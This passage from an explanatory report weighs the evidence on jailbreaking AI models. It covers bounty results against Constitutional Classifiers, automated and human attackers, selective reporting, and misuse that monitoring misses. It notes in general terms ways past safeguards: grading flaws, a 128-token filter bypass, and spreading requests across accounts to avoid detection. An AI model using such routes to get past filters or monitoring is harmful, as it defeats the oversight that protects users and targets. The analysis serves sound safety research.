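In nine reports, people got a model protected by the first version of Constitutional Classifiers to answer at least seven of ten questions. Automated attacks on the later version mostly failed, and no single technique got answers to all ten of the new questions. This doesn't show that people were better attackers, because both the questions and the classifiers had changed.

People and programs also no longer work separately. Some of the bounty's participants used other language models to develop their attacks, Pliny used agents, and OpenAI's four firms combined expertise with automated testing. Automated attackers often start from techniques that people invented. People seem to add the ability to notice an unexpected weakness, such as a flaw in the grading or 128 tokens that get past a filter, while programs can try far more variations with little effort. Measuring which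 contributes more would require giving both the same target, feedback, time and judge, which none of these tests did.

### Limits of evidence from live services

#### Unknown numbers of attempts

A posted jailbreak doesn't show how many attempts failed. Suppose that 1,000 people each send 50 jailbreak prompts to a new model, and that each prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of working. The chance that at least one of the 50,000 prompts works is over 99%. If people post screenshots only when they succeed, readers can't tell from a screenshot whether such prompts work once in 10,000 attempts or half the time.

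The bounty avoided part of this problem by recording all usage, but its estimate of hours has a wide interval. Hours are also a poor substitute for the number of calls to the target model when some participants write prompts by hand and others use software.

#### Selective reporting and commercial interest

Security companies such as LayerX and Gray Swan sell protection against the attacks they report, so they benefit from striking headlines. Developers sell the models under attack and benefit from system cards that report few problems. Without falsifying anything, a security company can mislead readers by putting the highest of several success rates in the headline, and a developer can do so by choosing prompts that make the previous model look weak.

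A finding is more credible when it goes against the publisher's interest. For example, Anthropic admitted that its bounty system refused 44% of traffic, and OpenAI reported that its own search found new jailbreaks.

#### Patches and differences between accounts

Unannounced updates make tests of live services hard to repeat, as Rando and colleagues complained. OpenAI's regression tests, which repeat old jailbreaks on each new model, can detect whether a known attack works again but not whether a close variant would.

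Two people may also face different safeguards on the same day. OpenAI refuses more kinds of requests from accounts it considers risky, and fewer from approved security researchers. A tester who sends hundreds of disallowed requests could easily be classed as risky and underestimate what a careful attacker would get on a new account.

#### Misuse that nobody detects

Evidence about real attackers is the scarcest kind. Companies monitor for suspicious activity and ban accounts, which is how Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies. The Indian Express also reports that experts have doubts about such monitoring, because companies must track an enormous amount of activity and are wary of banning legitimate users. The known cases are those that monitoring caught, so they probably underrepresent attackers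 who split their work into harmless-looking requests or spread it over many accounts.
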